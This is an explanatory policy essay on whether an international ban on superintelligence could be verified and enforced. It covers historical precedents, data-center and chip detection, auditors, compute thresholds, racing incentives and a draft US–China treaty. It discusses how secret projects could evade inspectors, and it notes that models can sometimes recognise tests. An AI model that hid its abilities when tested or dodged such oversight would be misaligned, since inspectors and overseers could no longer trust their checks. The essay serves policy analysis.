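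The guidelines came under more strain once there was money to be made. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with approved material. The public found out months later from the journal *Science*.

Asilomar is an attractive precedent for a moratorium with a lifting condition because the scientists met the condition quickly. They could do so because they knew how to weaken a bacterium and could test whether it survived, but AI developers have no comparable way to make a superintelligence harmless if it escapes.

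### Human cloning

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then outlawed human reproductive cloning, which means producing a cloned baby. Britain did so in 2001, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Attempts at a global treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. The United States has never passed a federal ban and relies on funding limits, the FDA's claim of authority over clinical use, and state laws.

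There is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one but never produced evidence. A DNA test could expose a breach by matching the child to the adult donor, but someone would first need a reason to suspect cloning.

The ban on human cloning has held, but few people have had a strong reason to break it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds for a child. Cloning has become more practical since then, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys by the same general method. Still, most people who want a child have better options, and a government that cloned a gifted physicist would have to wait decades to find out whether the clone wanted to work in physics.

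### The weapons treaty and the Soviet breach

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so whether a laboratory is legal depends partly on what its owners intend. The treaty does not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

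The Soviet government had helped negotiate the treaty, but soon after signing it, they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. The wider Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and scientists argued about the cause for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Two years later, a study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind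 of the facility.

This is the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty. The violation was enormous and killed dozens of people in a large city, yet outsiders learned its full extent only from a defector. Most countries appear to have obeyed the convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. That is a real achievement, but a ban on superintelligence would need much better compliance, and therefore much stronger verification.

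### How officials applied a disputed definition

Gain-of-function research shows what can happen when officials must enforce a ban on a loosely defined kind of science. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the term, in its broadest sense, covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. That would include a great deal of harmless biology. The dispute is about experiments that make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Some virologists want to learn which mutations would let bird flu spread between people, so that they can watch for them in nature and help prevent a pandemic. Critics fear that a lab worker could become infected during these experiments and start one.

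In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. It encouraged everyone else doing such research to stop voluntarily. Officials hoped to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took more than three.

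This definition was fairly narrow, but it depended on what someone expected an experiment to do. The NIH initially identified 18 projects, then asked the scientists running them to assess whether the pause applied to their work, according to answers published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The total eventually reached 21. Ten of these later received funding through case-by-case exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause allowed an exemption if the head of the funding agency found the research "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. It is hard to believe that nearly half of the projects were urgent in the ordinary sense.

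Officials also decided that some borderline work was outside the pause. In 2016, NIH managers flagged a proposal from the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to insert pieces of bat coronaviruses into MERS viruses and test whether the hybrids could infect human cells. The pause's definition included MERS, but the managers and a review committee concluded that the pause did not apply, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research. MERS is too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus for these hybrids to have caused the pandemic. Two people reading the same definition could reasonably have disagreed about whether it covered the experiment.

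The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review for projects "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pandemic pathogens. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the health department had set no standard for interpreting that phrase, so agencies could apply it inconsistently. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the review group only ever considered four projects. It approved two with changes and found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two unacceptable as proposed. The low number could mean that scientists were proposing very little of this research or that agencies failed to refer it.

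### A stricter policy with a wider definition

In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had a tougher policy. Reason (2025) noted that September that the order's deadlines had passed without one. By the time the policy appeared in July 2026, the suspension had stopped 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half of the projects were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

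The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has "a substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. The policy covers any biological agent, so scientists can't rely on a list of viruses to tell whether the ban applies.

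Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes can receive funding only after an independent panel finds that it doesn't belong in the banned category. "Could potentially" means that experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no figure for a non-trivial likelihood or a substantial risk, so scientists have to judge where one becomes the other. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected results of the banned kind can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

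ASPR's summary of the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls it "a single, clear standard". But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objects to the policy's broad categories and says that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM (2026)).

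The pause affected 21 projects, the review four and the suspension 40. Much of this variation probably came from officials deciding differently which projects were covered, though the research also changed over those years. An AI law that banned anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would give officials similar freedom to decide what it covered, and under the Sanders–Casar bill a mistake could mean prison instead of a lost grant.

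Both this policy and the recombinant DNA guidelines relied on controlling research grants. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such work would require further legislation, because a scientist with private money can mostly carry on. A funding ban would restrict the leading AI companies even less, because they pay for their research with revenue and private investment.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use the same form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it escaped and found enough food, it could spread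 largely unchecked among people, animals and plants.

The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously wanted to build mirror cells. The group thought this was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had the means to go against the recommendation.

The 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which it mentions only in a footnote. It leaves most computational work unrestricted, so a scientist could use federal money to design a mirror organism on a computer but not to make one. No government has passed a law against the research, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, according to Huxiu.

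Of these cases, mirror life is the closest to superintelligence, because scientists want to ban something that doesn't exist on the basis of harm they can only infer. But banning it would mean giving up far less. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. No comparable industry is spending billions of dollars to build mirror bacteria.

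| Case | What the rule forbids or forbade | Who wanted it | How a breach could come to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | Many molecular biologists | Publications, colleagues | Held, then ended after seven months in favour of safety rules |
| Human cloning | In many countries, producing a cloned baby | Very few people | A DNA test | No confirmed breach |
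| Biological weapons | Developing, making or keeping them | Some militaries | Leaks, defectors, intelligence | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | New federal money for work enhancing three kinds of virus | Some virologists and health officials | Grant applications and reports | Ended after three years, with exemptions for 10 of 21 projects |
| Mirror life | Creating mirror organisms, by scientists' agreement and US funding rules | A few synthetic biologists | Publications, perhaps unusual orders for materials | Not yet tested |

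### The problem with arguing from precedents

Researchers interested in slowing AI have collected many more examples. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that history offers "a surprising array of cases" in which people delayed or abandoned promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. He had found about 160 candidate cases but said many needed much more investigation.

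The research group AI Impacts collects a narrower kind of case in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*: someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. One example is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also draws on nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers. Katja Grace, who co-founded the group, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people who fear a catastrophic machine should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building it.

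These collections are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they are less useful for estimating how often bans work. For example, petrol cars may have displaced early electric ones only because the batteries were poor. The figure for geoengineering greatly overstates a company's incentive to pursue it, because much of the benefit of a cooler planet would go to people who hadn't paid for it, whereas an AI company can charge its customers directly.

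Anyone arguing from precedents also chooses which ones to mention. If half of 100 bans had failed, a supporter could still fill a long article with the 50 that held, and an opponent could fill one with the 50 that failed. Supporters of restraint regularly cite cloning and embryo editing, while the Soviet weapons programme is more useful to sceptics. Maas's long list reduces this problem, but even a complete list would include only the cases that historians know about.

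Secret breaches can further distort the record by making bans look more successful than they were. Without the Sverdlovsk leak, the defections and the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Biological Weapons Convention might look like one of the great successes of arms control. Other governments may have run secret programmes that failed, and then closed them without telling anyone. But the record also misses some successes, because restraint that works gets little news coverage and few people write histories of weapons that nobody built.

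The past cases offer the least evidence about bans on commercially valuable technology. Recombinant DNA is the closest of the five to AI in economic value, since a large biotechnology industry grew out of it, but scientists held back for only seven months. Governments have sometimes phased out products that were already profitable, such as the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers could sell substitutes that still kept food cold. ControlAI thinks narrow AI could be a similar substitute for superintelligence. That would make a ban much easier to sustain, provided that narrow systems could do most of what customers and governments want from general ones.

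## Could forbidden AI research be detected?

A secret attempt to build a frontier AI model would need far fewer people than the Soviet biological weapons programme, but its chips, power supply and cooling equipment would be hard to hide. Inspectors would look for those first. Smaller projects would be harder to detect, especially a new idea that a few people can test on a modest computer.

Much of the recent work on this problem comes from people who want strong restrictions on AI, including several at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt. Even so, they acknowledge in their papers that inspectors would miss many things.

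### Data centers and chip sales

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data center must be before outsiders can't find it. They measure size in H100s, Nvidia AI chips that researchers use as a standard unit. The times in the last column are based on one H100 performing very roughly 10^15 operations a second.

| Size of site | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to perform 10^25 operations at full speed |
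|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 12 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 4 months |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 3 years |

Real training runs get perhaps half the full speed, so they would take about twice as long.

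Satellites are the least intrusive tool because they don't require access to the site. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these results apply only when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

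Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centers, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a steady load day and night. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centers, told 404 Media for *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Finding a building also doesn't show what happens inside it, and even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats satellite pictures as one tool among several.

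The middle row of the table is a problem for existing proposals because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could reach 10^25 operations within a year. Both the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's training licence start at that threshold. ControlAI's licence for data centers starts at 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s, which would fit in the container.

Governments could also track each new chip from the factory to the data center. Very few companies control the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Tracking would be moderately intrusive, since companies would have to disclose what they buy and sell, but nobody would read their code.

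Chips sold before the ban are harder to trace. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

A government that expected a ban could also stockpile chips in advance. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project estimated, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for detection. These chips could perform 10^27 operations in about eight days at full speed.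 The estimate is rough, because the project's staff disagreed about how to model such a diversion.

### Training runs inside known data centers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. A compute threshold is a convenient stand-in for danger because inspectors can calculate the most computing a site could have done from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

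*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check a company's account of how it uses its AI chips. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and meters could measure the power the chips used. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. If the declared work explained only 60% of the electricity, the company would have to account for the rest. Security features built into the chips could keep similar records, and some might eventually enforce limits themselves.

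These methods could reveal a large undeclared training run at a known site. But they would miss a run spread over many small, unmonitored sites, a technique called distributed training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have, or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic such a run might produce. Skilled evaders could perhaps disguise this traffic.

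A threshold for training is also a poor measure of the abilities a model gains afterwards, so one draft agreement from MIRI sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training.

Monitoring of this kind is more intrusive than chip tracking because it could expose a company's models, data and code to a rival. Baker and colleagues want the equipment to check these without revealing them, but much of the necessary technology had not been built and tested in 2025. It would also have to withstand serious attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

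If inspectors couldn't trust the equipment, the owner could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This cruder method would work, but it would also stop all the harmless computing the chips were doing.

### Auditors, records and employees

Inspectors can't learn why someone ran an experiment by counting operations, so somebody has to look inside the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 measures that could help. One is to station full-time auditors at the main AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is to have an AI system read a company's code and experiment logs and report only signs of forbidden work, so that inspectors would see fewer trade secrets.

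Companies could also register research plans in advance and keep records that inspectors could request. Periodically, five or more employees from different divisions might have to sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. Signing takes little effort and makes it harder for one manager to hide a project, though it wouldn't stop a group of employees who had agreed to lie.

An auditor might discover things that satellites and power meters wouldn't reveal, such as that a small experiment was testing a new training method or that a company was using a powerful model only internally. But auditors can't see work that staff do elsewhere, and clever programmers might trick an AI reviewer with disguised code. Regular tests of the company's models would provide a cross-check, because an unexplained jump in ability could mean that someone had found a better method. Models can sometimes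 recognise a test, so a surprising score could justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

Employees can reveal projects that no auditor knows about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. This is one of the least intrusive measures on the list, and governments could start it immediately.

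Whistleblowing is less likely to expose a secret project when few people know about it or when those people are loyal. If each person on a project had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87% with 100 people but only 18% with ten. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Automation reduces the chances further, because replacing researchers with AI agents leaves fewer people who might talk.

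Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff and allows a country to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although no country has yet done so. Scher also considers lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. When cheating is rare, even a fairly good test would flag mostly innocent people. If 10 of 10,000 researchers were cheating, and the test caught 80% of cheats but wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, it would flag eight cheats and 999 innocent people.

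### How better algorithms erode a threshold

As AI methods improve, a system that once needed more computing power than the law allows becomes easier to hide and may no longer exceed the limit.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.6 × 10^22 in four years, after six halvings.

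Reducing the computation needed changes who could do the research. A group with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, but only 12 days to perform 1.6 × 10^22.

The eight-month figure is only one estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four others and gets a yearly improvement of about 2.5 times, or a halving every nine months. But the main estimate in that pool is for the computing needed to run a model, while a training threshold depends on the computing needed to train one. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate.

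| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Operations needed after four years to match 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 6 × 10^22 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 times | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10^20 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 8 × 10^16 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that a single H100 could do the job in little more than a day. The rates in the last two rows would cut that to less than three minutes, which is a good reason to doubt that they could continue for four years.

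The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Companies seldom disclose how much computing they used, so researchers have to estimate trends from a few models. Much of the improvement may come from better training data, including data that stronger models produce, rather than better algorithms. Even if a ban stopped all research on algorithms, anyone with access to a strong existing model could still use it to teach a new one cheaply.

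A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold every year, but each reduction brings smaller sites under the rule, which satellites and power records can't find. Barnett points out that computing limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

### Can a government police ideas?

Because of this erosion, some supporters want to restrict research as well as training. The strongest objection is that nobody could enforce such a rule without watching researchers. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Some research needs no chips at all, such as thinking through a better training method on paper.

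Inspectors would therefore have to watch researchers. Scher's list includes monitoring software on their work computers, review of papers before publication, secured offices without personal phones, and sting operations. Probably tens of thousands of people have the right skills, but estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether they include every software engineer. A government could use these powers to intimidate critics or block research it disliked. Scher acknowledges this danger and says some of the listed measures may turn out to be undesirable.

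In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that a superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. The weapons precedent is fair, but weapons research involves far fewer people and far less everyday software than AI research does. The argument about freedom is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon.

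A researcher who secretly discovered a better method would find it hard to use on monitored chips. Engineers report that many methods work in small experiments and then work less well in large ones, so the researcher would have to test it on the large clusters that inspectors would be watching. Inspectors could also read the code for every large training run and ask about any method that nobody had published before the ban.

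Experiments give this reply some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had put ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000, but the gain could be as little as a factor of 20 for a run of only 10^16 operations. This also suggests that the more dramatic rows of the table overstate the erosion, since someone who shrinks a training run that far would lose many of the gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also ties progress closely to computing. In its model, halving the growth of computing would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, though the model assumes that software alone can't set off runaway progress.

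These results are not conclusive. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 operations, and its conclusions about modern models rely on extending the trend 100,000-fold. Some methods also work at any size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network steady. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress could stall if computing power stopped growing, but also that researchers confined to small runs might learn to get much more out of them.

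The law might also slow research without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into frontier work to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, as investors and most scientists left the field. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, instead of Epoch AI's factor of ten. After four years, a developer would still need 4 × 10^23 operations to match what 10^24 can achieve today. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people who remained could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

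Scarce computing power is a serious obstacle for a lone academic, who has nowhere to test an idea at scale, but much less of one for a government with a secret data center. Secret projects would also become harder to detect as AI takes over the research, because they would still need chips but hardly any of the rare experts whom inspectors could interview. A ban that tried to catch every forbidden idea would require surveillance that a free country should not accept. A narrower rule could cover large training runs and research inside known AI companies while leaving most individuals alone, but it would probably miss some forbidden work.

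### If a breach stays secret

Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering a secret project in any given year. The chance that it stays hidden for three years is 0.7^3, or about 34%. If five separate projects face the same odds, the chance that at least one stays hidden that long is about 88%.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly a secret project could become dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the trailing country starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If the secret project has a 30% chance of being discovered each year, its chance of catching up undetected is 70% when it starts on the first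 day, 77% when it starts after one year and 84% after two.

Gan's figures are illustrations based on assumed growth rates, and catching up with a frozen leader isn't necessarily dangerous, because the leader may have stopped well short of the danger level. But the model shows why a fixed inspection schedule can fail. In it, someone who starts cheating after a year and is discovered ten months later has already overtaken the leader. The other country also needs time to respond, so discovering the cheating on the last day before being overtaken would be too late.

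Supporters can point out that inspectors may deter cheating even if they are unlikely to catch it. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery before the cheating government catches up is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. That would be acceptable for most treaties. If one success could be irreversible, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear, the chance of success matters more than whether the government was wise to take the risk.

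To keep a project's chance of staying secret down to 5%, inspectors would need a 63% yearly chance of discovering it if it took three years, 95% if it took one year, and 99.75% if it took six months. No method described so far comes close to 99.75% for a small site. It would be easier to make the forbidden project take longer. If it took ten years, even a 30% yearly chance of discovery would leave it only a 3% chance of staying secret.

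### Bans that leave room for a missed breach

One way to gain time is to set the threshold far below the danger level. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and monitor everything above 10^22. That limit is very strict, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would prohibit training only above 10^27, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

If danger began at 10^27, a limit of 10^24 would start with a thousandfold margin. Better methods would use up that margin in seven and a half years at Tadepalli's rate, or in three years at Epoch AI's best guess. A limit of 10^27 would have no margin. The actual margin is unknown because nobody knows where danger begins.

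Limits on chips can help even if an inspector misses a site. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored data center. This would slow a secret training run, though the calculation above suggests that 16 chips could become enough for what now takes 10^24 operations. In Gan's model, the time available to respond shrinks because computing keeps growing, so a cap on total chip production would slow or stop that decline.

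The most drastic version would destroy existing AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They don't propose this, because it would stop people from using today's AI. Their plan keeps the chips running under supervision, so a government could quickly turn them to forbidden work if the agreement collapsed.

Bans on earlier steps gain time differently, by leaving a cheat with several steps to complete. The most important step is probably AI that can do AI research. Barnett notes that running a frontier model takes only a few chips, however many it took to train. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive. So once a model that can do AI research exists, a government that claimed to have deleted every copy would have no way to prove it. Inspectors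 would then have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model, as well as the large ones that could train its successor.

For this reason, Barnett and Scher want to stop such models before anyone trains them. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This rule may come too late to be fully effective, because agents at the leading companies already do a good deal of AI research. A secret project that had kept a copy of one of their models could use it for research from the start. A ban could still stop the next generation of models, but inspectors would have to plan for the existing ones.

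A ban on the final step alone, like the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement, leaves the least room for error. Once automated researchers and the data centers to run them are in place, a breach might take only weeks. Inspectors with a 95% chance of discovering a breach over a full year would miss one that took less than a month more than three times out of four.

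## Would rival countries keep to a ban?

Inspections deter a government only if it stands to lose more by getting caught than it could gain by cheating. The possible gain depends on whether a country could control a superintelligence it built, which nobody knows. Leaders who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a ban serves their country.

### When does it pay to race?

Suppose two equally advanced countries can each stop or race. The table shows how much the first country values each outcome, on an invented scale. The second country's values mirror these.

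| First country | Second country | Value if the winner can control superintelligence | Value if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 3 |
| Stops | Races | 0 | 1 |
| Races | Stops | 4 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, one country racing is slightly less bad than two, because a country without a competitor would probably take longer and might still change its mind.

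If the first country's leaders are sure that the winner would be in control, racing is their better choice whatever the rival does. Their country gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The same is true for the other country, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two countries signed a treaty while they believed this, each would have a reason to cheat from the first day.

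If a country's leaders are sure that nobody could control superintelligence, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does. The country's payoff is 3 instead of 1 if the rival also stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. It would stop without a treaty, though it would badly want one to restrain its rival.

Most leaders are presumably unsure. Let p be the probability, in the first country's judgment, that the winner could control superintelligence. Against a rival that stops, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and stopping is worth 3. Racing is better only if p is above 2/3. Against a rival that races, racing is worth p and stopping is worth 1 − p, so racing is better if p is above 1/2. The country's best policy is therefore:

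- to stop, whatever the rival does, if p is below 1/2
- to do the same as the rival if p is between 1/2 and 2/3
- to race, even if the rival has stopped, if p is above 2/3

A treaty with good inspections helps most when p is in the middle range. At p = 0.6, for example, a country does better by stopping only if it thinks its rival will probably stop too. Inspectors could give it that confidence without changing anyone's mind about AI.

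Penalties could help at higher values of p. If cheating carried an expected penalty of one point, racing against a rival that had stopped would never be worth more than stopping. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty for those caught would have to be two points. But sanctions might not deter a government that expected to control a superintelligence before they took effect.

The cutoffs depend on the invented values. A government that dreaded its rival's victory might change the 0 in the table to −1, and would then race against a racing rival if p were above 1/3. Governments can also disagree about p. If one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, the cautious country stops, the confident one races, and the cautious country faces what it expects to be a disaster. So supporters of a ban may achieve more by persuading the leaders of rival countries that superintelligence would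 be uncontrollable than by designing better inspections.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, whose compute limits came up earlier, have since written a much fuller agreement, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

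Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries that are powerful or have special influence over AI development might get seats later. The researchers want only a few governments to decide on changes so that the council can respond quickly. This arrangement is realistic about which countries build frontier AI, but countries such as India would be asked to accept limits they had no vote on.

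The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. Inspectors would check that the runs they monitored used approved methods, for example those on a list.

The coalition would have to find the world's existing AI chips as well as track new ones. Intelligence agencies and police would work together to search for the existing chips, and anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a monitored site. The drafters reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

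At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether the owner was running an existing model, which would be legal, or training a new one. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips. These could distinguish between uses more precisely, so owners could do more with their chips and would see fewer inspectors. The United States and China could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, so they wouldn't have to trust a shared agency.

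The research restrictions would cover work that advances general AI towards superintelligence, and work that could defeat the inspections. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as software for self-driving cars. If a different approach began to look capable of producing superintelligence, the coalition could restrict that too.

Scher and colleagues call these restrictions unfortunate but necessary, because better methods would otherwise make the compute thresholds less effective. They worry especially that a sudden advance could make the thresholds obsolete before anyone had time to lower them. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

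### Cheats, outsiders and an end date

Inspectors can discover a secret project, but they can't stop a government that openly decides to build superintelligence. The coalition would respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements. Their wording seems to leave room for sabotage or military force. A real treaty would need to be clearer, because in a crisis a government could start a war by misjudging what its rival would treat as grounds for an attack.

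Countries outside the coalition could face the same responses if they worked towards superintelligence. Members would also stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking machines. To persuade countries to join, the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could also use sanctions. The drafters expect the United States and China together to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country. They still consider worldwide enforcement essential, because otherwise the next most advanced developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

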